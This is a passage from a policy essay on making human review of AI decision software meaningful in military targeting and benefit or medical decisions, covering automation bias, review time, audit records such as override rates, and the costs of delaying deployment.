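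Evidence from soldiers is scarcer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public who had done the same task. That suggests training helps, but the cadets were volunteers completing a 12-minute survey, not soldiers in combat.

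When software is nearly always right, reviewers may stop looking for errors. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made this mistake more often with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People can also trust software too little. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew overrode it.

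### Why approval in seconds is weak protection

A reviewer with ten seconds can only compare the software's proposal with the information already on the screen, which the software has usually selected too. If the proposal rests on an outdated file, the summary will look consistent. To find the error, the reviewer needs a second source, such as a recent satellite picture or the patient's full notes, and time to check it. Under time pressure, the pathologists relied more heavily on wrong advice and made larger errors, though they didn't accept wrong advice more often.

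Proper review of targets may take less labour than it seems. The American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If two officers had each spent 30 minutes on every target, the work would have taken 1,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 125 officers. An army could staff this review with a small part of the labour that Maven saves.

More review time is not enough on its own, because an officer can study a file for an hour and still approve a doubtful target if the rules allow it. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets proposed by the Lavender system in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. An army should therefore record the required level of confidence along with the review time.

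### What to record

Three simple records show whether human review is real, but each can mislead if an auditor reads it alone.

| Record | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Most approvals take less time than opening the file | A specialist recognises a routine case |
| Override rate | Staff override far fewer proposals than the software gets wrong | The test cases were harder than the real ones |
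| Reversals on appeal | Most challenged refusals fall | People with strong cases are more likely to appeal |

The override rate is much more informative when compared with a measured error rate. If tests show that the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases and staff override 1 percent, they catch at most a fifth of its errors, even if every override is right. A supervisor can measure the share they catch by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and counting how many the staff stop. In a targeting headquarters, this would have to be done in exercises so that nobody could act on a false target.

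Appeals can't show how many unchallenged refusals were wrong. An independent doctor could review a random sample of 400, and if 10 percent were wrong, the true rate among all unchallenged refusals would probably be between 7 and 13 percent. The agency should publish the result and record the software version with every decision. Without that record, it can't tell whether a rise in errors came from a new model, new staff or a stricter policy.

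### What restraint costs

Any delay in deploying a good tool harms the people it would have helped. Suppose a food agency's new software would correct 200 wrongful refusals a month, so that two months of testing would leave 400 families without benefits for a time. But the software might also have a hidden fault that would cut off 3,000 families before anyone noticed, and testing would find it. If the chance of such a fault is 25 percent, testing spares 750 families on average and is worth the wait. At 10 percent, it spares only 300, and the agency would do better to start at once and watch closely. The break-even point is about 13 percent.

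Agencies can make a restraint less burdensome by automating only the less harmful decision. Colorado's law allows AI to speed up approvals and requires a clinician only for refusals. An army can similarly let software remove doubtful targets from a list immediately but require a person to check every addition. Both approaches have drawbacks, because easy approvals let through some unnecessary treatment, and a launcher removed from the list may fire.

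The risk of losing business to a less careful rival falls mainly on companies that adopt a restraint alone. A test that the buyer requires of every bidder removes that risk among them, but an army still has to consider an enemy that doesn't wait for tests. The army could allow lower-risk uses first, such as searching reports, while it continues to test target ranking. When a commander can't wait for the test, the waiver should expire after a few weeks, and an official should have to review the override and error records before signing another.
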